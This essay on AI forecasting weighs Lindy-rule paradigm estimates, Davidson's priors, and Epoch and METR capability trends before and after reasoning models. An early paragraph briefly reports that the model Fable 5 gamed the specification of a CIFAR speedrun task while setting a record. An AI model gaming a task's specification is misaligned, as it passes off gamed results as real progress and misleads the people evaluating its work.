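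By early 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One event is a weak test of their forecasts, but both men thought failure more likely than success, even though the task was easy to describe.

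All these problems had a fixed question and a reliable way to recognize an answer. A computer can check a proof, but researchers have to test a new training method in expensive experiments with noisy scores. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a case in between. The task was to train a network to recognize small pictures with 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Each run is short and the target is a number. Fable 5 found a technique 7.6% faster than the record, though it also found ways to game the task.

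Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind would not count the Riemann proof as the hardest kind of discovery. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he accepts that language models could do the deductions in general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he calls the models "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions, because Einstein had too little data to generalize from and could not have deduced them. One experiment in Zhang's account fits this view. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues showed a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law, and it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each.

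Such cases are nevertheless limited evidence for a claim as strong as "structurally", as Broad's mistake about chemistry suggests. In May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan himself called this a real conceptual advance because the solution introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature. Most of the inventions in Potter's list of duplicates also combined existing ideas, so a machine limited to recombination could still produce many inventions.

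### Shortening the wait

None of this contradicts Popper's argument. An agent that specifies a working training method in enough detail for an engineer to use it has invented the method. Tshitoyan's ranked compounds are conjectures with estimated probabilities, which the argument allows.

Machines may shorten the time between an idea coming within reach and somebody having it. That gap lasted decades for the maser. A system that could discard most bad combinations of known parts with little effort would bring some inventions forward without making them easier to describe beforehand. A forecaster who tried in 2020 to predict the date of the Riemann proof from the pace of human mathematicians would probably have named a year far too late. It is less clear whether the same will happen with AI's own methods. The 15% in Epoch's experiment came from a model that OpenAI had already replaced by the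 time Epoch published the result.

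## Estimating when the next AI paradigm will arrive

Even if no person or machine can describe the next AI paradigm, forecasters can estimate when it will arrive from how long earlier ones have lasted. Scott Alexander did this in "New Paradigms Won't Save You", his May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten. He accepted for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, but disputed that it must therefore be far off.

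When Alexander wrote, language models and the transformer were nine years old, so he expected a change as big as that one in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of it coming within three. He considered modern deep learning to be 16 years old, so he expected a change of that size in about 16 years, with a 25% chance of it coming within five. People who think language models will be enough for human-level AI expect it to take roughly three to five years, so if Alexander is right, the need for a new paradigm is a poor reason to stop worrying.

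### Where the nine years come from

Alexander's rule, which he calls Lindy's law, is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has, if you know nothing else about it. He illustrates it with geysers in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026. If all you know is that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived just at the end of a very long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

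The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that a paradigm has stood for *T* years and that you are looking at it at a random moment in its lifetime. The fraction of the lifetime that has already passed, *u*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole lifetime is *T*/*u* years, so a successor arrives within another *t* years if *T*/*u* is at most *T* + *t*, which means that *u* is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*). The probability of this is

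P(successor within *t* years) = 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*).

The probability reaches one half when *t* = *T* and one quarter when *t* = *T*/3. For language models, *T* = 9, so it reaches one half at nine years and one quarter at three years. For deep learning, *T* = 16, so it reaches one half at 16 years and one quarter at about five years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had used the same reasoning on the Berlin Wall. When he visited in 1969, the Wall was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) argues that Gott should have combined the Wall's age with what he already believed about how long such things last. Gott's answer follows only from a particular starting belief. In the version he defended, a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as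 one of 10 to 100 years, or of 1,000 to 10,000. People usually know more than that about how long something will last. In an example from Caves, a physicist, Gott's rule gives a woman at her 50th birthday party a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

Alexander recommends the rule only "in conditions of true ignorance", and several commenters on his Astral Codex Ten essay replied that AI researchers are not in that position. The researchers know how many people work in the field, how much money it gets and how earlier breakthroughs came about.

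Alexander's rule also implies, oddly, that the longer a paradigm has lasted, the longer you should expect to wait for the next one. A **hazard rate** is the probability per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Under the rule, it is one divided by the paradigm's age, or about 11% a year for a paradigm that is nine years old and under 6% for one that is 18. If no successor has appeared by 2033, the median wait will have grown from nine years to 16. As one reader pointed out, the average wait is infinite, because the probability of a long wait falls so slowly as its length increases. Alexander's nine years is a median and shouldn't be read as a predicted arrival date.

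Other readers tested the rule on past breakthroughs. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multilayer network in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 2007 would have expected to wait another 40 years and put the chance of a breakthrough within three years at only 7%, but one came in 2010. In 2011 the same person would have expected the next one in a year, but it took six. Alexander replied that he would give recent breakthroughs more weight, since the conditions of research may have changed. That is sensible, but it requires judging which conditions matter, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

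### Counting landmarks at a steady rate

A simpler assumption is that new paradigms arrive at a constant hazard rate, as clicks do from a Geiger counter. If the rate is λ a year, then

P(at least one within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

Alexander's list has two big landmarks in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026, deep learning and the transformer, so λ = 2/16 = 0.125. This gives a 31% chance of another within three years, a little above his estimate of 25%. But his list also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and, in 2024, reasoning models, which are language models trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. If all four count, λ doubles to 0.25 and the chance rises to 53%.

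Both figures are probably too high, because the 16-year window starts with a landmark, deep learning. Counting only the transformer gives a 17% chance within three years. One reader averaged the gaps between landmarks over the whole list, back to the 1950s, and got about 14 years, which gives 19%. With so few events, we can't tell from the data which rate is right, or even whether the rate is constant.

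The estimate depends more on which advances count as paradigms than on the formula. One reader argued that the transformer was not a new paradigm, just a clever improvement on the networks people already used for translation. Another proposed counting reasoning models. Several wanted to add backpropagation, the method of working out how to adjust each connection in a many-layered network, which became widely known in 1986. Alexander's own rule gives the following results for each starting point.

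| Last change of the size that matters | Median wait from 2026 | 25% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 38% |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 years | 13 years | 20% |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 14% |

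Someone who thinks human-level AI requires an idea as big as backpropagation can therefore apply Alexander's rule and still expect a long wait. His argument works best against the opponents he chose, people who object specifically to language models.

Researchers also date landmarks in hindsight. They worked out versions of backpropagation several times from the 1960s onwards, before most of the field noticed. The next paradigm may likewise already exist in a paper that few people have read, as immersion lithography did while the chip industry was listing replacements for optical printing. We would then be waiting for somebody to make it work, and neither formula estimates how long that would take.

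### One new paradigm or several

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, hopes to reach human-level AI with systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. Gary Marcus wants to supplement deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, an earlier reply to Alexander, Marcus answered the title question with "Probably so."

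It isn't always clear what would satisfy such critics. One of Alexander's readers reported that Marcus had recently conceded to him that Claude Code, a programming agent built from a language model and ordinary software, combines neural and symbolic methods. By the reader's account, Marcus still holds that only such a combination can reach human level, but doesn't expect Claude Code to get there soon. If so, the kind of system Marcus asked for already exists, but he thinks it needs further advances.

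This exposes a gap in Alexander's calculation. He estimates when *a* new paradigm will come, but the next one may not be enough. At a steady 0.125 a year, forecasters should expect 1.25 new paradigms in ten years on average, and

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 71%,

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−1.25) × (1 + 1.25) ≈ 36%.

If human-level AI needs three new paradigms, the chance of getting them all within ten years is 13%. One reader remarked that a determined sceptic could suppose it needs 20 to 100. At the same rate, 20 would take 160 years on average. The record of past paradigms doesn't rule this out, but a sceptic who picks such a number should be able to name at least a few of the missing paradigms.

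Continual learning was the piece that Alexander's readers mentioned most often. Companies normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so it can use what a customer tells it during a task but does not keep learning from its work as an employee would. Some readers thought continual learning required a fundamentally different design. Others replied that companies have little reason to add it, because they want to sell a product that behaves consistently and they replace their models every few months anyway. If these replies are right, the absence of continual learning is weak evidence that it is hard to achieve.

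A related complaint was that language models need far more examples than people do. One reader estimated that they need 10,000 to a million times as many. Another replied that researchers had just cut the data needed to train small models about a hundredfold. If that also worked for large models, it would reduce the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. But the improved models would still be neural networks, and perhaps still language models, so people would disagree about whether they counted as a new paradigm.

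### From an idea to a working system

An invention also takes time to develop. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT, and a similar delay would add five years to all of Alexander's dates. He replies that companies spent most of those five years building up computing power, which they now have. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model as large as a human brain.

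Readers raised three difficulties. OpenAI's researchers spent those years running experiments as well as waiting for bigger computers, and many of the experiments had to be done one after another. One reader guessed that the work would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's machines. Companies have designed their chips around the calculations that transformers need, so a very different method might run badly on them. And a system that learns by handling objects would need data that nobody has collected.

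On the other side, five years overstates the original delay, since Google was using a transformer called BERT in its search engine by 2019.

A short development delay lowers the near-term estimates much more than the later ones. Suppose a new paradigm takes two years to develop after it is invented. To be ready within three years, it must be invented within one, and the chance of that under Alexander's rule is 1/(9 + 1). The chance of having it ready within three years therefore falls from 25% to 10%, while the chance of having it ready within ten years falls only from 53% to 47%.

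The delay might be shorter still if the new paradigm needs little computing power. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, starts from a scenario that people worried about AI often discussed ten or twenty years ago. A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very modest hardware. Byrnes thinks something like this is still likely, though through a paradigm that nobody has discovered yet rather than through language models. His best evidence is the human brain, which learns a great deal while using about as much power as a light bulb.

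If Byrnes is right, a long wait for the next paradigm could end with almost no warning. Measuring language models would not help people predict it, and the new systems would at first look too weak to worry about. The limits of language models would also be no reason for comfort, though people often treat them as one. Alexander expects a new paradigm to carry on from roughly where language models stop, but a method that needs little computing power might go much further if run in a data centre built for language models. Nobody has shown that such a method exists in a form people could find and program, and Byrnes himself cannot describe it in full, so his scenario remains a conjecture.

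His dates are correspondingly imprecise. In a comment on Alexander's essay, he said he expected superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, then added that it might take more or less time.

How soon anyone finds the next paradigm also depends on how many people are looking. Alexander thinks that leading companies will not risk much on new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then further progress. This fits poorly with his own rule, because if companies have hardly been searching, nine years without a successor is weak evidence about how hard one is to find, and the hazard rate could jump as soon as language models stall. But "a few months" is a guess, and a long list of proposals is little help if they all share an obstacle, as with landing in fog.

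One reader thought all the money was going to language models, because no investor would back a rival approach that needed ten years to catch up. Another answered that LeCun, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had each raised more than a billion dollars to look for a different approach. That is a small share of what companies spend on language models, but far more than anyone spent on neural networks in 2007.

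Another objection is that paradigms do not arrive at regular intervals. Multilayer networks achieved little for decades, then succeeded once researchers had enough data and computing power. On this view, forecasters should measure the growth of those resources and give less weight to the years since the last breakthrough.

### Davidson's earlier method

Five years before Alexander's essay, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) had already estimated the chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Because he was forecasting AGI directly, he did not have to decide what counts as a paradigm.

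Tom Davidson imagined somebody who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the work and that nobody had succeeded yet. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that the forecaster starts by giving the first year a chance of 1 in *N*. After *n* failures, the chance for the next year is

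1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* sets how quickly failure should lower the forecaster's hopes. With *v* = 1, Davidson's main choice, the chance of success within the next *t* years works out as

*t* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *t*).

This is Alexander's formula with *N* − 1 + *n* in place of *T*. By adding *N* − 1, the forecaster in effect assumes *N* − 1 years of failure before the work begins.

A rule from Laplace sets *N* = 2. After 64 years of failure by 2020, it gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of success by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore based his choice of *N* on **reference classes**, sets of past cases used to estimate a base rate. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 examples, with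 a median completion time of 75 years. From this class and three others, he settled on *N* = 300, with a range of 100 to 1,000. This lowers the chance of success by 2036 to 16/379, or about 4%.

He also counted trials by resources instead of years, much as Alexander's reader suggested. Counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial doubles the central estimate to 8%, because the field has been growing unusually fast. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system raises it to 15%. After combining these versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

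A reader's comment on *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that AI research has no clear first trial, so the method's probability means nothing. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 does raise Davidson's high estimate, from 9% to 12% when he counts years as trials and from 15% to 25% when he counts researchers' work.

Davidson also considered the possibility that AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. Requiring two raised his estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. He had held the total chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, so making early success less likely moved probability into later years, including those before 2036. He also assumed nothing about how many breakthroughs researchers had already made by 2020, when only one might have been missing. By contrast, the need for a second paradigm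 cut the earlier estimate from 71% to 36%, but that figure applies to someone who knows that two are still missing, which hardly anyone is in a position to know.

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, which is the evidence most people would look at first. He meant 8% as a starting point for people to adjust using that evidence. So much evidence has come in since 2021 that the figure should now carry little weight as an estimate for 2036. Davidson's more lasting result is that decades of failure are weaker evidence against success than they seem. With *N* = 300, 64 failed years lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

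### How wide the answer should be

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord based a broad forecast on the disagreement among well-informed people, without counting paradigms. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that forecasters who are confident of a narrow range of years must think they are very unlikely to have missed something that those who disagree can see. He adds that many of these well-informed people give broad forecasts themselves. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

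A forecaster with a record of accurate dates for comparable inventions could reasonably object that disagreement alone does not make every view equally credible, and that someone with better evidence should not have to average their estimate with everyone else's. The long-range forecasts that Albright, Mullins and others scored give little reason to think that many people have such a record.

Ord's own distribution is much like the one Alexander's rule gives. Setting *T* to 12 years, to match Ord's median of 2038, gives an 80% interval from about 1 to 108 years, against Ord's 3 to 100. The two differ mainly over the next five years, to which the rule assigns a probability of 29% and Ord about 20%. Ord is forecasting AI with dramatic effects on the world, and Alexander only a new paradigm, so the resemblance doesn't confirm either forecast. But Alexander's rule, read as a whole distribution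 and not as "nine years", implies about as much uncertainty as Ord thinks people should have.

Such a wide distribution can still change a decision. Ord once thought that powerful AI might come too soon for him to write another book. He estimates that it takes about five years from planning a book until enough people have read it for it to have a real effect. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, because there is only about a one-in-five chance that the AI arrives before then.

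## AI capability trends before and after reasoning models

A forecaster can also extrapolate a trend in measured AI capabilities without counting paradigms. The usual argument for this is that the past rise was partly due to unforeseen inventions. If such inventions keep coming at about the same rate, the trend will continue, so extrapolating it already accounts for methods that nobody can name yet.

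Scott Alexander goes further in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He expects the next paradigm to start where language models stall and to keep going "at the same rate". He argues that earlier paradigms became useful when an old method could no longer turn more computing power into better results.

The arrival of reasoning models is a weak test of this view, because they are still language models and progress with earlier ones had not stalled. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and Alexander's own list of landmarks includes their method. Two organisations have measured progress before and after that date.

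### How the two measures work

A benchmark that separates good models from bad ones in 2023 is useless once every new model gets nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen of them and requires at least four scores for each model. It assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the published scores:

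expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable values if other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock. Each model then attempts the same tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes:

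P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and *b* sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike most office work, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job.

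### A forecast from early 2024

Epoch AI has estimated the change in the index several times. It fitted a line with a single bend to data up to December 2025, and later fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of each kind, using data up to September 2026. METR (2026) gives doubling times for the horizon over several periods. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals for the index and METR's confidence intervals for the horizon.

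| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, separate lines | 6 points a year, March 2023 to February 2025 | 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| ECI, one line with a bend in April 2024 | 8.3 points a year (6 to 11) | 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) |
| METR time horizon | Doubling every 196 days, 2019 to 2025 (162 to 223) | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161), or every 89 days since 2024 |

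METR's earlier period includes some reasoning models, so its row understates the contrast.

Suppose that somebody had extended the index at the end of February 2024. The best model was Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5, and the rate up to then was about 8.3 points a year. The forecast for June 2026, 2.28 years later, would have been

126.5 + 8.3 × 2.28 ≈ 145.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 162.5, 17 points above the forecast. That gap was most of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which was 25 points above the forecast. Even a forecast of 11 points a year, the top of Epoch's range, would have been 18 points too low. At 8.3 points a year, models would have reached 174 in late 2029, three years later than they did.

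These calculations are rough because the scores come from different editions of the index. They also favor the forecaster by assuming a slope that Epoch calculated later. The record score hardly rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus a year later, so someone who looked only at that year would have predicted almost no progress.

A forecast of the time horizon would have missed by more. METR puts two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023, at about three and a half minutes each. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached one or two hours by February 2026, depending on the starting version. According to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is nearly three times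 the higher forecast.

### A bend without much of a jump

Reasoning models changed the slope of the capability trend far more than its level. On Epoch's separate trend lines for the two kinds of model, the first reasoning model was 4.7 points above the level expected of a non-reasoning model, or about nine months of earlier progress. AI Impacts looked for jumps worth at least ten years of progress, so this one would have been too small to count. The smaller o1-mini scored within the range that Epoch's line gives for the next non-reasoning model, and only the full o1, in December 2024, scored clearly above it.

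Alexander correctly predicted where a new method would start but was wrong about how fast progress would continue from there. It continued at more than twice the old rate, which adds about eight points each year to the error of a forecast that extends the old trend.

The change was also hard to recognize as it happened. METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed one smooth trend from 2019 onwards, and the first reasoning models fell on it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that time horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than their historical rate, without any very large jumps. A forecaster who updated the trend line every six months would have caught up with the change within a year or two, but someone who had made a ten-year plan in early 2024 would have needed a new one.

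The newer line may be steepening as well. Extended to November 2026, it gives 168, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that interval, about five months ahead of the line. METR has separately estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. It thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused much of this but found no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

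### How much of the bend is real

Part of the speed-up in METR's figures may come from how METR measures task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models made the easier gain mainly in 2024, just when progress seemed to speed up.

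METR's scale for measuring time horizons is more even above 30 minutes, and horizons still grew fast in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling every 97 days. Both estimates are noisy, and the second rests on few tasks. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It warns that horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable.

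The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans seem to affect the trend less. The blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for these errors in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

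Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking it against later data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three measures: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, an index of unusual machine-learning problems that models get only five attempts at, without outside tools. This exception may be due to chance, since WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning works best in those fields because a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

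It is also unclear how much of the change the invention itself caused, because within the same few months companies began to use more computing power for reinforcement learning and for running their models. The bend in Epoch's line falls in April 2024, before any reasoning model came out. That date may be an artefact, because the two halves of the line had to meet, and a sudden jump in September would pull the bend earlier.

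Both measures may also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers agree that measurement is getting harder.

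A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the projection by about 15 months at a doubling every 89 days, or by 2.7 years at the older rate. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the lag would keep growing.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks METR's trend points to the early end of that range, but he allows for later dates because computing power may run short around 2028, models may remain unable to learn continuously, and he may be wrong about everything.

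### The Olympiad forecast

Few people make numerical forecasts of AI progress far enough ahead to be tested. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Paul Christiano had separately said 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at least 16%. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that AI won gold in July 2025.

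The result favours Yudkowsky's figure over the superforecasters' by about seven to one. Christiano expected to predict progress in theorem-proving by extending roughly straight trend lines, though he doubted that anyone could extend one so far from such an early point. Yudkowsky suspected that progress depended on a missing trick, like the one AlphaGo brought to Go. The systems that reached gold standard were language models that reasoned at length in ordinary language, a method that people discussing the problem in 2022 hardly mentioned.

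### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Some of the rise in AI's abilities comes from using more computing power. Researchers call most of the rest algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the halving time for AI in general at about a year.

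*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that 91% of the efficiency gain at the scale of the largest 2025 models comes from two changes, rather than from many small improvements averaging out, as such steady halving suggests. The two changes are the transformer and a 2022 rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Earlier work implied that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and published results on other innovations added less than another tenfold. They could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times only after comparing transformers with an older network design at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

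*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can mislead a forecaster. Analysts usually assume that capability *C* is the product of algorithm quality *A* and training computation *T*, so they calculate *A* as *C*/*T*. In an extreme alternative,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

a better algorithm helps only when there is enough computing power to exploit it. Let *A* be 100. With *T* = 10, capability is 100, and with *T* = 100 it is 10,000. Nobody has invented anything in between, but an analyst who divides *C* by *T* will see algorithm quality rise from 10 to 100.

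Some of the smooth progress since 2017 may therefore be the delayed benefit of one invention, realized as computers became more powerful. Extending that trend assumes that computing power will keep growing, and it may not allow for any new invention. A less worrying explanation in the same paper is that researchers may have developed methods whose benefits appear at large scale because they expected more computing power. With less computing power, they might have found other methods.

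If a few large inventions supply most of the gain, even an accurate long-run average is a poor guide to the next few years. If inventions as important as the transformer arrived at random, once a decade on average, a five-year period would contain none 61% of the time, and a trend line fitted to such a period would understate the long-run rate. The index's trend line before reasoning models covered an even shorter period, barely two years.

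### The dispute over biological anchors

Forecasters had argued about this before reasoning models existed. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when AI would transform the economy. It became known as "biological anchors" because she used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, around 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹. Her forecast was for the first year in which

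*M* × *E* ≥ *R* × 2^(−*n*/*h*),

where *M* is the money available for training, *E* the number of operations a dollar buys, *R* the requirement in 2020, *n* the number of years since then, and *h* the time in which better algorithms halve the requirement. She set *h* at two to three years and got a median of about 2050.

Yudkowsky criticized the method in December 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when human-level AI will arrive by asking when computers could get 20 watts. Machines use resources differently from brains, and new methods change how much they need. *R* therefore describes a system that nobody will build, much as Feng-Hsiung Hsu's calculations described a Go machine that nobody built. Using a steady halving time does not solve this, because it requires assuming that the next big idea will reduce the resources needed by about as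 much as the last few years of small ideas did.

Holden Karnofsky replied that the framework was better for setting bounds than for naming a year. If a wasteful method would become affordable by a certain date, a better one could only bring that date forward. Defenders of the framework could also cite evidence that algorithms had improved fairly steadily. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's conclusion that improvements in several fields were mostly incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". But Grace had warned that people tend to measure the problems that are improving fastest.

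Yudkowsky's objection has held up better as a criticism of the date. Between 2020 and 2026, the requirement would have fallen about fivefold with a halving time *h* of two and a half years, and about 500-fold with one of eight months, though Gundlach's results suggest that only very large models gain that much. Karnofsky's defence has also held up, since the corrections have mostly shortened the wait. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, who do not depend on her method, expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023.

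In January 2026 Cotra used METR's trend to forecast AI time horizons at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. By 5 March she considered her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative", though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the model's horizon.
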